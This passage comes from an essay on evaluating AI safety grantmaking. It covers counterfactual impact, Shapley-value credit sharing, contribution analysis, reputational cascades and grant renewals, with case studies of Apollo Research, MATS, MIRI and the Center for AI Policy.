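One reader asked whether GiveWell had made up these probabilities. A staff member agreed that they were subjective guesses, but said that GiveWell had occasionally checked how many of the programmes it turned down found money elsewhere. An AI safety fund could do the same with little effort, because many funders publish their grants. If 14 of the last 20 projects it narrowly rejected went ahead at full size within a few months, it should assume that most of the projects it narrowly accepted would have gone ahead without its money too. The best applicants would probably have found other funding even more easily.

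In AI safety, the displaced money often belongs to Coefficient Giving, because it is much larger than the other funders. It would probably spend that money on another AI safety grant that its staff consider nearly as good. A small donor who trusts the staff's judgement therefore loses little by displacing Coefficient Giving's money. But a donor who gives independently because they think Coefficient Giving chooses badly may indirectly fund more of the grants they dislike.

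### Money that a grant attracts

A grant can also bring in money from others, which fundraisers call leverage. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) uses an imaginary charity to explain how to count it. The charity buys $5,000 of pills, the purchase leads a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them, and together they save 1,000 lives. The government's $5,000 would otherwise have saved 250 lives.

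In 2011 GiveWell would have counted everyone's costs, which gives $10 per life. Later it would have halved the government's costs, because the government's alternative was half as effective, which gives $7.50. Since 2017 it has counted only the charity's costs and subtracted the 250 lives the government would have saved anyway, so the charity saves 750 lives for $5,000, or $6.67 each.

The current method correctly measures the difference the charity made. But the government could do the same calculation for its own $5,000 and also claim 750 lives, so the two claims would add up to 1,500. If the pills are useless without distribution, the charity's Shapley value is 375 lives and the government's is 625. The charity's cost per life is then $13.33, twice GiveWell's figure, although nothing about the programme has changed. Donors can't compare two charities fairly if one reports the difference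 it made and the other reports its share.

A funder can easily overstate the value of the money its grant attracts from others. *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson's 2025 review for Manifund, describes how two regrantors gave $9,000 towards an annual survey of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after one of its staff saw the proposal in a Manifund post, and other donors gave $12,000. Manifund could say that the $9,000 attracted another $17,000. But if that money was given because of Manifund and would otherwise have funded work 80% as good, moving it added only $3,400 worth of value.

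What a donor would otherwise have funded can matter more than the quality of the new project. Good Structures' *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* compares two ways to influence a gift of $1 million. Moving it from a project that produces 95 units of value per dollar to one that produces 105 adds 10 million units, as does moving it from a useless project to one that produces 10 units per dollar. A group that persuades a conventional foundation to fund mediocre AI safety work could therefore achieve more than one that helps an experienced safety donor choose slightly better grants. However, experienced fundraisers find it slow and difficult to persuade donors who have never shown interest in a cause.

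### Should shares guide decisions?

Sempere argues that funders should try to maximise their Shapley value per dollar, because a group can do badly if each member maximises the difference they make. He imagines 20 people who can either join a project that needs all of them and is worth 100, or work alone on projects worth 10 each. If each expects the others to join, each thinks that joining makes a difference of 100. They all join and produce 100 in total, but they could have produced 200 by working separately. If they compared Shapley values instead, each would get 5 for joining and 10 for working alone, so they would work alone. *Cooperative or competitive altruism* goes further and calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about such cases.

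Many people dispute dividing credit equally among funders. Suppose three funders have already committed to a project worth 300 units, and a fourth can either join them or pay for a project worth 20 that nobody else will fund. Joining would give the fourth funder 75 units of credit but add no value, so it should fund the smaller project.

A funder can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the project would produce 300 units but needs three grants. Two funders have already paid, and the third could produce 150 units by itself elsewhere. If the third funder compares 150 with its share of 100, it will decline, and the world will lose 300 units to gain 150. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised this kind of objection to judging an act by one's share of the total long before funders took up the question.

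Defenders of the Shapley value reply that both examples misuse it. Once the others have committed, their choices are fixed, and only one funder still has a decision to make. With one decision-maker, the Shapley value equals the difference that funder makes, so it gives the right answer in both cases. The defenders are right, but they also concede most of the argument, since their reply means that a funder whose partners have already decided should look at the difference it will make.

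The defenders have a stronger case when nobody has committed yet. Large funders watch one another, so GiveWell's decision about Togo may depend on what it expects the Global Fund to do, and vice versa. In the example with four funders, each might reason that the other three will pay. If two of them withhold their grants for that reason, the project fails and everyone loses 300 units. The funders would do better to agree that each will pay three quarters of a grant.

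The funders first have to work out which plan produces the most in total. The 20 people in Sempere's example only need to compare 200 with 100. Shares can help funders agree how to divide the cost, but can't replace that comparison.

A funder deciding where to send its next dollar should estimate the difference that dollar will make, taking into account how other funders will react. Shapley shares are more useful for looking back, for example when several funders want to publish results that readers can add up without double counting, or when a fund compares the records of grantmakers who often backed the same projects.

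Shares also depend heavily on who counts as a separate participant. In Sempere's vaccination example, the charity's reminders lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's share is 250,000. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the share falls to about 45,000. AI safety grants raise the same problem because a funded project also needs its founders, staff and mentors, and perhaps a company that provides access to its models. With ten participants, the full calculation needs a value for each of the 1,024 possible groups, and nobody knows what most of those groups would have achieved.

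### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, a London group that tests whether AI models deceive people, started in May 2023 with eight staff. Open Philanthropy gave it $1,535,480 in startup funding. That year, Apollo Research wrote that it had also received about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from others. Between August and December, regrantors at Manifund gave it $335,000. According to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, three of the regrantors coordinated the first $310,000, which was Manifund's largest grant at the time.

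Apollo has since grown to around 40 people, built early tests for scheming (an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals), and tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. All of this is part of the total result. Manifund's regrantors supplied about 14% of the early money if the other funders gave $2 million, but that percentage doesn't measure the difference they made or their Shapley value.

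The purpose of the money is a better guide to the difference it made. Apollo said it could already pay its existing team for about a year, and asked for money for three posts that no other funder had covered. It put the full cost of an employee at about $200,000 a year, so $335,000 would pay for roughly 20 months of one person's work. It is much easier for the funder to defend the claim that it paid for those extra months at a promising new organisation than the much larger claim that it helped to create Apollo.

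Even the smaller claim assumes that nobody else would have filled the gap. Apollo reported that several funders had given less because they expected others to give more or thought someone had already covered its needs. That suggests the regrantors' money replaced little other funding at first, although Apollo was asking for donations and so had a reason to stress the gap. Manifund saw the same problem among its regrantors. Richardson's review includes a recollection of a "regrantor game of chicken", in which everyone thought Apollo was a good choice but nobody was sure whose budget should pay for it.

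Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a further grant of $2,178,700. If Manifund's regrantors had turned Apollo down in 2023, Open Philanthropy might have given more, or given it sooner. In that case, the regrantors' money would have brought some hiring forward by a few months. The best way to find out is to ask the Open Philanthropy grantmaker what they would have done.

An example with invented numbers shows how the Shapley value would work here. Suppose Apollo would have produced 100 units with only its earlier funders and 110 with Manifund's money as well, and that Manifund's money would have achieved nothing without the earlier funders. Manifund's grant therefore added 10 units. If the earlier funders count as one participant, Manifund's Shapley value is 5. If Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund count separately, and both were necessary, it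 is about 3.3. Dividing the credit in proportion to the money each funder gave would assign Manifund almost 16 units, more than the 10 its grant added.

Manifund estimates that Apollo, which now has a for-profit company, raised about $20 million from investors in 2026, and infers a roughly tenfold return on the regrants. It seems to have divided the $20 million by roughly $2 million of early funding. If so, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund could claim the same multiple. Together, the three would claim about $23 million, more than the company raised, leaving no credit for Apollo's staff, its later funders or the investors. Manifund makes a similar but larger claim about its early support for Timaeus, another research group.

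Manifund acknowledges that the Apollo grant was less exciting than some of its others because it came after $2 million from larger funders. In a review, Richardson also prefers early grants to late additions for organisations that already have plenty of money. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but an early grant doesn't always make a large difference. Manifund gave Timaeus its first research grant, but Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway, and credits Manifund mainly with getting it started several months sooner. A late grant could easily achieve more if it pays for a post that would otherwise be empty.

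### The cost of claiming credit for policy

Dividing credit for a law is even harder. Suppose five groups worked on a clause that requires AI companies to report serious incidents. Each might tell its donors that the clause would have failed without its help. All five could be right if the clause needed every group, and all could be wrong if any one group would have been enough.

Publishing such a claim can also hurt the group that makes it. Legislators want voters to see a law as their own work. If a group announces that it wrote a clause, opponents can attack the clause as the work of a lobby funded by technology billionaires, and the legislator may not take the group's next call. An official who shared a draft in confidence may stop sharing drafts. The other four groups may be less willing to join the next campaign if one group has taken credit for their work. Publishing exact shares would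 hardly help, because a group that claims 40% of the credit for a law implies that its allies and the legislator deserve only 60% between them.

These costs fall mainly on groups that have influence to lose, since a group that no official listens to can boast freely. A funder who rewards public claims of success will therefore tend to favour groups with little influence, and may push influential ones to damage the relationships that made them effective.

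A funder can avoid some of this by asking each grantee for a confidential account that names everyone else who contributed. If it supports several groups that worked on the same law, it can compare their accounts. If five groups each claim to have been decisive and don't mention one another, the funder has good reason to ask more questions.

### Contribution analysis

Some evaluators don't divide credit into shares. *Contribution analysis* (Mayne, 2008) sets out a method for judging cause and effect when an experiment isn't practical. Evaluators use it to judge whether and how a programme plausibly helped to produce a result, without estimating what percentage of the result it caused.

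On Think Tanks' *Contribution analysis by John Mayne* (2010) lists the evidence needed to claim that a programme contributed to a result. The programme must have a reasonable theory of how it would work, accepted by at least some of the main people involved. It must have carried out its planned activities, and the expected chain of results must have followed. The evaluator must also consider other possible causes, and either show that they mattered little or acknowledge what they contributed.

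The evaluator defines the question, writes down the theory, gathers the existing evidence and drafts an account of what happened. The evaluator then looks for weak points in the draft, collects more evidence about them and revises the account. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* recommends repeating these steps, because new evidence often changes the theory.

FAR.AI's work on Gemini would suit this method. The theory is that FAR.AI's disclosure led Google to build its own manipulation tests and use them to improve the model. An evaluator would ask who at Google received the disclosure, when work on the tests began, and whether the tests covered the topics FAR.AI reported. The main rival explanation is that Google had planned the tests anyway. If an engineer could show that the project began in response to the disclosure, the case that FAR.AI influenced Google would be much stronger.

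Under contribution analysis, a grant can also count as a contributing cause even if the result would have happened without it, as long as it was a necessary part of some combination that was enough to produce the result. In the example where four funders all pay and any three would have been enough, each funder meets this test, because each belongs to a group of three that could not have succeeded without it. This matches most people's sense that all four helped. But a funder deciding whether to pay again also needs to know that the project would have gone ahead without its money.

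The method's main weakness is that a plausible story is easy to write after a success. Once a law has passed, every group that met a legislator can describe a chain of events from its meeting to the final vote. A funder can make this harder by asking for the theory and the main rival explanations before the result is known. Someone who believes one of the rival explanations can then check the account. For FAR.AI, that person could be a Google employee who worked on manipulation before the disclosure.

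## Reputation: what other people say about a grantee

A Google employee who watched the company respond to FAR.AI's disclosure could tell a funder what happened. More often, funders hear from people who know of a grantee but have no firsthand experience of its work. They rely on these opinions because a new organisation has few results to show, and because so much depends on the people running it. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, once wrote that when the fund seriously considered a project but rejected it, the reason was usually doubt about whether the applicants suited the project.

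### First-hand judgement, expert opinion and hearsay

Suppose a funder asks three people about FAR.AI. An engineer who has run its manipulation tests says they give consistent results. A psychologist who studies persuasion has read the paper and thinks the tests measure something real. A grantmaker says that people in Brussels think highly of the organisation. The engineer and the psychologist are both judging the work, one from first-hand experience and the other from expertise. The grantmaker is reporting a reputation and may have no opinion of their own.

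The funder can ask the engineer which tests failed or the psychologist what the paper left out, but the grantmaker can only suggest someone else to call, who may also be repeating what they heard. Reports can also grow stronger as people repeat them. "I've heard they're good" can become "everyone says they're good" within two conversations, even though nobody has looked at the work in between.

The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that its traditional donors had turned it down and that it would have to close unless it raised more money within 30 days. The centre said one reason it was given was that a funder had heard from third parties that it was not a valuable funding opportunity. A recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund told the centre that they didn't know Washington well and had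 mainly deferred to people who did.

Deferring may have been sensible in both cases. But the centre could not respond to criticism it had never heard, and other donors could not tell whether the third parties had seen its work in Congress or were repeating someone else's opinion.

### Why ten opinions may count as two

Suppose each adviser's rating of a grantee is the grantee's true quality plus an error, and the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of ρ. If all the advisers are equally accurate, the average of n ratings is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ratings:

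n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten advisers with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent advisers. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, because the result approaches 1/ρ as n grows. Even a thousand of them would count as slightly fewer than two.

If each adviser is typically wrong by 2 points on a ten-point scale, the average of ten independent ratings is typically wrong by 0.6 points. If the advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the average is typically wrong by 1.5 points. Three independent advisers would do better, with a typical error of 1.2 points.

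The formula uses the correlation between advisers' errors, not between their ratings. It isn't a problem if advisers agree because a grantee is good. Advisers share errors when they learned from the same people, heard the same impressive talk or asked one another what to think. The 0.5 correlation is only an illustration, but even at 0.2, ten opinions count as about 3.6 independent ones.

An adviser whose errors are independent of the others' is therefore very valuable. If a funder already has ten advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, an eleventh from the same circle adds the equivalent of 0.02 independent opinions, while an equally accurate outsider adds one full independent opinion. To get that benefit, the funder has to give the outsider about 35% of the weight instead of one vote in eleven.

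The same calculation applies to bad reputations. Eight funders and individuals had declined to support the Center for AI Policy, and one AI safety researcher warned small donors to be wary for that reason. If the refusals have a correlation of 0.5, the eight count as about 1.8 independent ones. Some of the refusals also had little to do with the centre's quality. Coefficient Giving explained that it set an especially high bar for lobbying groups, partly because gifts to them get less favourable tax treatment.

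### Information cascades

Opinions can become worthless as evidence even when everyone behaves sensibly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this happens in an informational cascade, where people do best to copy those who decided before them, whatever their own information suggests.

Suppose half of all new groups are good, and each grantmaker forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time. The grantmakers then say in turn whether they would back a group, and each hears the earlier answers but not the reasons. The group is weak, but Ann, who answers first, forms a good impression of it.

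| Grantmaker | Private impression | Answers already heard | Chance that the group is good, as they see it | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Good | None | 70% | Yes |
| Bob | Bad | Yes | 50% | Yes, after tossing a coin |
| Carol | Bad | Yes, yes | 57% | Yes |
| Dan | Bad | Yes, yes, yes | 57% | Yes |

Bob's bad impression cancels out Ann's good one, so he tosses a coin and ends up saying yes. Carol can't tell whether Bob agreed with Ann or tossed a coin. The two favourable answers suggest a 75% chance that the group is good, and her own bad impression lowers this only to 57%, so she says yes too. Dan realises that Carol would have said yes whatever she thought, so he learns nothing from her and faces the same choice, as does everyone after him. A funder who called ten grantmakers could hear ten favourable answers that all came from one mistaken impression.

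Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, give the chance that a cascade settles on the right answer, where p is the chance that one private impression is right:

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

When p is 0.7, this is 75%, hardly better than asking one person. If 31 grantmakers had each formed an impression independently and then voted, the majority would have been right about 99% of the time.

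The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model in 1992. People choose from a huge range of options, only one of which is right. Some have a tip, which is either exactly right or worthless, and they can't tell which. Suppose the first person follows a tip and the second picks the same option. The second person either had no tip and copied the first, or had a tip for the same option, and two tips would almost never agree unless both were right. A third person with a different tip should therefore ignore it and join them. If the first tip was worthless, everyone may end up on the wrong option.

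A slightly better-informed person can make the group less accurate by speaking first. If Ann's impressions were right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Bob would defer to her, and so would everyone after him. The group would then be right 71% of the time, not 75%. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving is the obvious candidate for Ann's role, and a grant from it can start a cascade as easily as a spoken opinion can.

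There are only a few dozen AI safety grantmakers in the world, and they consult one another as a normal part of their job, so one person's view could reach most of them within a week. New donors often consult them too. *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* describes how a donor asked institutions in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, for help with judgements he found too hard, and they lent him experts. That was probably better than guessing, but it means that a new source of money doesn't always bring a new opinion.

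Real grantmakers can avoid much of this by giving their reasons. The danger is greatest when busy people pass on only a verdict. If Bob told Carol that he had tossed a coin, she would know that his answer added nothing to Ann's. In a version of the model where people see one another's private impressions as well as their decisions, a large group eventually settles on the right answer.

Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on so little information. As Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, patients waiting for a transplant sometimes refuse a good kidney because earlier patients refused it. One doctor who examined the kidney and published the results could change their minds. Similarly, a grantmaker who investigates an unpopular group first-hand could change other funders' minds about it, especially if they explain what they found.

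### How well first impressions of researchers hold up

Even first-hand impressions can be poor evidence when they come from a short meeting. In early 2023, an anonymous senior AI safety researcher checked their own past impressions of 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already cared about AI safety. The researcher recalled how promising each person had seemed at the time, then rated how promising each seemed in 2023, often after looking up what the person had done since.

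On a ten-point scale, the average change was 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The average is small because ratings that had been too high roughly cancelled out those that had been too low. The standard deviation matters more, and it is large given that most ratings lay between 5 and 8. If the changes followed a bell curve, about one person in seven had their rating change by more than two points.

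The early and later ratings may have been only weakly related. If each set had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which would fit that narrow range, the correlation between the two sets would be about 0.2 (1 − 1.37² / (2 × 1.1²)). If each standard deviation were 1.5 points, the correlation would be about 0.6.

The two people the researcher now rated highest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". Ratings of people who had made the best first impressions mostly stayed the same or fell a little, while ratings of those who had made poor ones varied more and tended to rise. This pattern is expected when first ratings depend partly on luck. First meetings seem to have been fairly useful for identifying people whom a safety organisation might hire, but poor for identifying the exceptional ones. That is a serious weakness for funders who practise hits-based giving, because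 most of their results depend on exceptional people.

These figures may make the first impressions look more accurate than they were, since the researcher rated them from memory, knowing how people had turned out. The later ratings were also opinions and may have reflected reputation. Sixty judgements by one person can't show how accurate other people's judgements are, but they are a good reason for funders not to judge an applicant by another funder's one bad meeting. The founder of METR, which helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach, has said that an AI company once discussed firing her because people weren't excited about her work.

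### Judging the advocate instead of the campaign

The best case for relying on reputation comes from politics, where results can mislead even more than opinions do. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011) argues that funders should evaluate advocates rather than particular acts of advocacy.

Teles and Schmitt compared two American campaigns. Health care reform became law in 2010 after decades of work. The campaign for a limit on carbon emissions also had years of publicity, well-funded groups and support from large businesses, but its bill never reached the Senate floor. They thought the difference might have been mainly luck. If so, a funder who judged the two campaigns by their results would have learned little about which was better run.

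Teles returned to the point in *A shield not a sword*, Firetail's 2023 interview with both men. He compared advocacy to spinning a revolver with 20,000 chambers every day. Advocates need to have a bullet loaded when the moment comes, but mostly can't control when it comes. So one group might do excellent work for ten years without passing a law, while another with a terrible strategy passes one.

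Teles and Schmitt would ask whether an organisation adapts when its tactics stop working, whether it finds talented people, and whether others in its field listen to it. They called the last of these probably the most important to know, and also the hardest to find out. Rivals for the same money may judge a group too harshly, and its leaders' friends may be too generous. People may not tell outside consultants the truth. Teles and Schmitt still thought that people who work on the same policy generally learn which of their peers do good work and which ones policymakers take seriously.

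Teles and Schmitt's argument is a persuasive criticism of judging a group by one law, because a reputation built over ten years reflects many more events. It is less convincing as evidence that reputations are accurate. They relied on long experience and did not test whether the groups with the best reputations went on to have the most influence. Levine, in *how to evaluate advocacy*, admired the argument but described it as "largely free of data and citations".

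A funder can get better evidence than general reputation by calling legislative staff and asking whom they consulted on a bill, whose wording they used, and whether the grantee ever told them something that turned out to be wrong. A staff member who remembers the grantee finding a loophole in a draft is giving first-hand evidence, whereas general praise may just be politeness. The funder should choose some of the people to call, since a grantee will naturally suggest its friends.

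Some of what people tell funders is never made public. An official might say privately that a group had offended a committee, or a former employee might describe a founder who bullied staff. The researcher who warned small donors about the Center for AI Policy thought that large funders often knew things like this and had good reasons not to publish them. Anonymous critics might stop talking to funders who published what they said.

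Such information can matter more than anything in a grantee's report, so a funder would be foolish to ignore it. But if it is kept secret, the grantee can't correct mistakes in it. The centre's director replied that if a funder had told him whom he had offended, or why his proposals were unrealistic, he would probably have accepted its judgement, but that no funder ever had. Funders can often pass on the substance of a complaint without revealing who made it, which at least gives the grantee a chance to answer.

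### Insularity and unwritten criteria

The centre closed in June 2025, and its director then published a long criticism of how AI safety funders make decisions. He checked the public profiles of the AI safety grantmakers at five major funders and found none who had worked as a grantmaker at a foundation outside effective altruism. Most had moved between research, community-building and grantmaking within that movement. He argued that they had learned their methods from one another and had little chance to discover which ones worked, because results were late and unclear.

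He also objected that the funders scored most policy applications without a written rubric, or did not score them at all. He had spent five years running grant rounds for homelessness services, where a rehousing programme could earn up to 3 points for getting its clients health insurance and up to 8 for providing the flats it had promised. In its rejection letter, Coefficient Giving praised the centre's policy thinking but expressed doubts about its "political aptitudes", without defining these or explaining how it had judged them. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored applications from −5 to +5, but each manager gave only a single overall score.

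One of that fund's managers replied that no functional fund had formal criteria. This was wrong, since several foundations publish theirs. Another grantmaker made the better objection that grantees would try to score well on the criteria, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with junior congressional staff. The director answered that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings. That would help, but somebody would still have to judge quality, probably by asking people in Washington.

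Others pointed out that grantmakers are hard to hire because few qualified people want to do the job full time. A commenter suggested recruiting from other fields, since much of the skill carries over and newcomers could learn about AI. But people with mainstream experience may not think independently. Teles told Firetail that people in philanthropy generally are "very median hugging" and uncomfortable departing from accepted practice. Still, recruits from elsewhere would at least make different mistakes from the existing staff, which alone would make their opinions more valuable.

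The director had a stake in the argument, and another account of the closure listed internal causes, including hiring mistakes. His criticism of the letters still seems right, because they contained almost nothing he could check or correct. It is less clear that rubrics would have led to better decisions. A grantmaker who has heard that a group is weak can give it two points out of five for political skill. A rubric would help more if it made grantmakers record who supplied each judgement and whether that person had seen the work.

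Grantmakers can also use a framework that falls between a fixed formula and unaided judgement. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *assessing advocacy* describes one that rates a campaign on nine conditions, including whether it has effective champions and whether the timing is right. The framework is meant to support expert judgement, and a low rating gives the grantmaker and the grantee something specific to argue about.

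The field's insularity also affects whose opinions reach funders. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the academic researcher Naomi Saphra compared outsiders' wariness of the field to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". If academics keep their distance, funders lose some of the critics best able to judge technical work. Training may not solve this. In *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, Kim (2026) says she is recruiting existing grantmakers to help develop a new BlueDot course for AI safety grantmakers. They know the work best, but they could also pass their blind spots on to newcomers.

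### Successes that cannot be made public

In March 2026 a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote that many of the most impressive successes they knew of were too sensitive to describe. They advised readers who doubted this to ask other grantmakers in private. As with the OpenAI board seat, people outside those conversations have to take the claim on trust.

Secrecy is often legitimate, since a group can lose its access by claiming credit in public. But a group with no successes can also say that its best work is secret. Suppose 80% of effective groups and 50% of ineffective ones claim a confidential success. A donor who thought a group had a 50% chance of being effective should raise that only to 62% after hearing the claim.

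The donor could learn much more by agreeing with the grantee on an evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement, reads the messages and speaks to the official or company involved. The evaluator could then publish a short statement, for instance that the group had claimed three confidential successes and that documents supported two. If such a check confirms a success for 60% of effective groups but only 5% of ineffective ones, a confirmation would raise the donor's estimate of the chance that the group is effective from 50% to 92%.

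The evaluator should also ask about confidential failures. A meeting that annoyed a minister is at least as likely to stay secret as one that persuaded them, so a funder who hears only about successes will overrate private lobbying. Grantees can also write a dated account at the time, so that the story doesn't become more flattering over the years, and leave it with a lawyer or the funder until publishing it can no longer hurt anyone.

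### How to get more independent opinions

The easiest improvement is for a funder to ask each adviser to write down a rating and the main reason for it before the group discusses the grantee. If advisers have to speak in turn, the most junior should go first. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some US Navy courts still do.

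Asking for a percentage is better than asking for a yes or no, because it shows that Ann is confident and Bob is guessing. Adding a "maybe" option can make the answers less useful. If impressions are right 70% of the time and people especially want to avoid large mistakes, everyone might say "maybe" whatever they thought, and nobody would learn anything.

A funder should also ask every adviser what their opinion is based on. If six people praise a researcher and four of them rely on the same conference talk, the funder has at most three separate sources. It can then look for people who have seen something else, such as a former colleague, an engineer who tried to reuse the code, or an official who received the advice. It could also remove the authors' names from a research paper before asking for a review, although specialists in a small field will often guess them.

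Praise from critics is especially useful because it is harder to earn. Suppose a grantee's friend would praise 95% of good projects and 70% of bad ones, while a critic of the grantee's approach would praise 40% of good projects and 10% of bad ones. If the funder initially thinks the project has a 50% chance of being good, praise from the friend raises that to only 58%, but praise from the critic raises it to 80%. Criticism from the friend would lower it from 50% to 14%. A funder might therefore ask friends what worries them most and ask critics what the grantee does well.

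Funders can also test how much their grantmakers agree by having several of them rate the same few applications without discussing them. Widely different ratings would show that an applicant's chances of funding depend heavily on who reads the proposal. Even if the ratings were close, they could still be wrong, since all the grantmakers might share the same error.

Letting one grantmaker act alone, as Manifund does with its regrantors, can also help. In the cascade example, if everyone in Bob's position had trusted their own impression instead of tossing a coin, the chance of settling on the right answer would have risen from 75% to 84%. A grantmaker who backs an unfashionable group and explains why gives other funders new information, even if the group fails.

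## Renewals and later funding as evidence

A renewal is stronger evidence than an adviser's praise because the funder is putting more money into the grantee, while an adviser who is wrong loses little. A renewal also rests on better information than the first grant did. When MATS needed money for its second cohort, a funder could speak to the first fellows, read what they had written and check whether the organisers had kept to their budget.

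How much outsiders learn from a renewal depends on how often the funder also renews weak grantees. Suppose it renews 90% of strong grantees and 60% of weak ones. Someone who thought a grantee had a 50% chance of being strong should raise that to 60% after a renewal and lower it to 20% after a refusal. The refusal shifts the estimate more because this funder renews most grantees, including most weak ones.

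### Old reasons and missing renewals

The grantmaker who recommended the first grant often investigates the renewal too. That person knows the grantee best, but is also judging their own earlier choice, and refusing the renewal may look like admitting they chose badly. A funder can reduce this problem by having a colleague investigate the renewal, or by asking whether it would fund the grantee if this were a first application.

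A funder can also reuse its reasons for one grant to justify the next without checking them. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $50,000 to Ought, a nonprofit trying to put ideas from AI alignment to practical use. It had already funded Ought a few months earlier. According to the fund's *April 2019* (2019), its reasoning was "largely the same" as before, and it repeated that the approach was interesting and the team was strong. The only new reason was that Ought got almost all its money from two sources and wanted more funders. None of these reasons concerned what Ought had done since the first grant. That is understandable so soon afterward, but it means the second grant added almost no evidence about Ought's work.

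The fund prepared better for some other renewals. In the same round, it funded a researcher mainly to give her time to find the right role. The grant's manager warned that if she applied again in six months to do independent research, they would read much more of her work before deciding. For three other researchers, the fund said in advance that staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, would assess the results. Outside assessors have less reason than the fund to defend the original decision.

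A missing renewal can be even harder to interpret. In 2026 a blogger who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five AI safety groups, including MATS and Apollo Research, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He asked why Coefficient Giving needed more grantmakers when it could just pay these groups. One of its senior grantmakers declined to discuss particular groups, but gave several reasons why a good grantee might still be short of money. The grantee might want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, or its next project might be useful but not as good as other uses of the money. It might have grown since its last grant, and staff could not reinvestigate each grantee every few months. It might also be waiting for a renewal that nobody had time to investigate.

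The funder in the earlier example renews 90% of strong grantees and 60% of weak ones. If it had time to process only half of those renewals, it would renew 45% of strong grantees and 30% of weak ones. A renewal would still raise the estimated chance that a grantee is strong from 50% to 60%, but the lack of one would lower it only to 44%, rather than 20%. A funder could prevent a lot of unfair suspicion of its grantees by telling other donors which applications it has rejected and which are still waiting.

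### MATS from 2019 to 2025

The first of Coefficient Giving's repeated grants to MATS was not really a test of MATS, although the series looks like a run of successful tests. Coefficient Giving traces the programme to a $250,000 grant it made in 2019, apparently the one to Stanford University that December. According to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, the grant's purpose was "to support student education about global catastrophic risks". Two academics who taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction" planned to spend it on student research and a speaker series. At the time, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) mentioned neither AI nor a summer programme for software engineers.

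The funder may have known more about the students' plans than it published, but on the public record, the grant is better evidence for supporting able students with few restrictions than for anyone's ability to foresee MATS. Treating $250,000 as the cost of starting MATS is also misleading, because the same two academics received another $1.5 million before the first grants that named the programme.

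Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* lists $2.6 million for the programme, which by then covered governance as well as technical research. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists every cash donation for 2024 and 2025 by donor and date.

| Date | Amount from Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures | Purpose | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | $250,000 | Student education at Stanford | Open Philanthropy |
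| January 2021 | $1,500,000 | Student education at Stanford, over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2021 | $195,000 | MATS, as a two-month programme | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2022 | $1,008,127 | Second cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | $2,047,268 | Third cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | $1,538,000 | Third cohort, through a second organisation | Open Philanthropy |
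| June 2023 | $1,240,840 | Fourth cohort, not counting a separate grant | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | $2,641,368 | MATS | Good Ventures |
| 2024 | $4,042,029 | MATS | MATS |
| 2025 | $20,011,710 | MATS | MATS |

Funding for MATS rose about a hundredfold between November 2021 and 2025. Coefficient Giving saw each cohort before paying for later ones, so the increases are better evidence of quality than the first grant. But they don't measure quality directly, because a programme with hundreds of fellows a year costs more than one with five, and Coefficient Giving had much more to spend by 2025.

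The renewals also came mostly from one funder. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supplied 96% of MATS's cash donations in 2025. Other donors should therefore treat the renewals as one funder's opinion, updated as new evidence came in. They also can't tell what would have made that funder stop, because its detailed investigations of MATS are private.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy explained its first grant to MIRI in unusual detail. MIRI did mathematical research on how to make advanced AI systems reliable, and few outsiders felt able to judge it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to submit five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the papers, and a programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

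The reviews were mostly unfavourable. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' view by comparing the five results to one to three years' work by an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

MIRI had predicted that, without a lot more discussion, reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If this prediction was right, the reviewers' reaction was poor evidence against MIRI, but the funder still had very little evidence of any kind.

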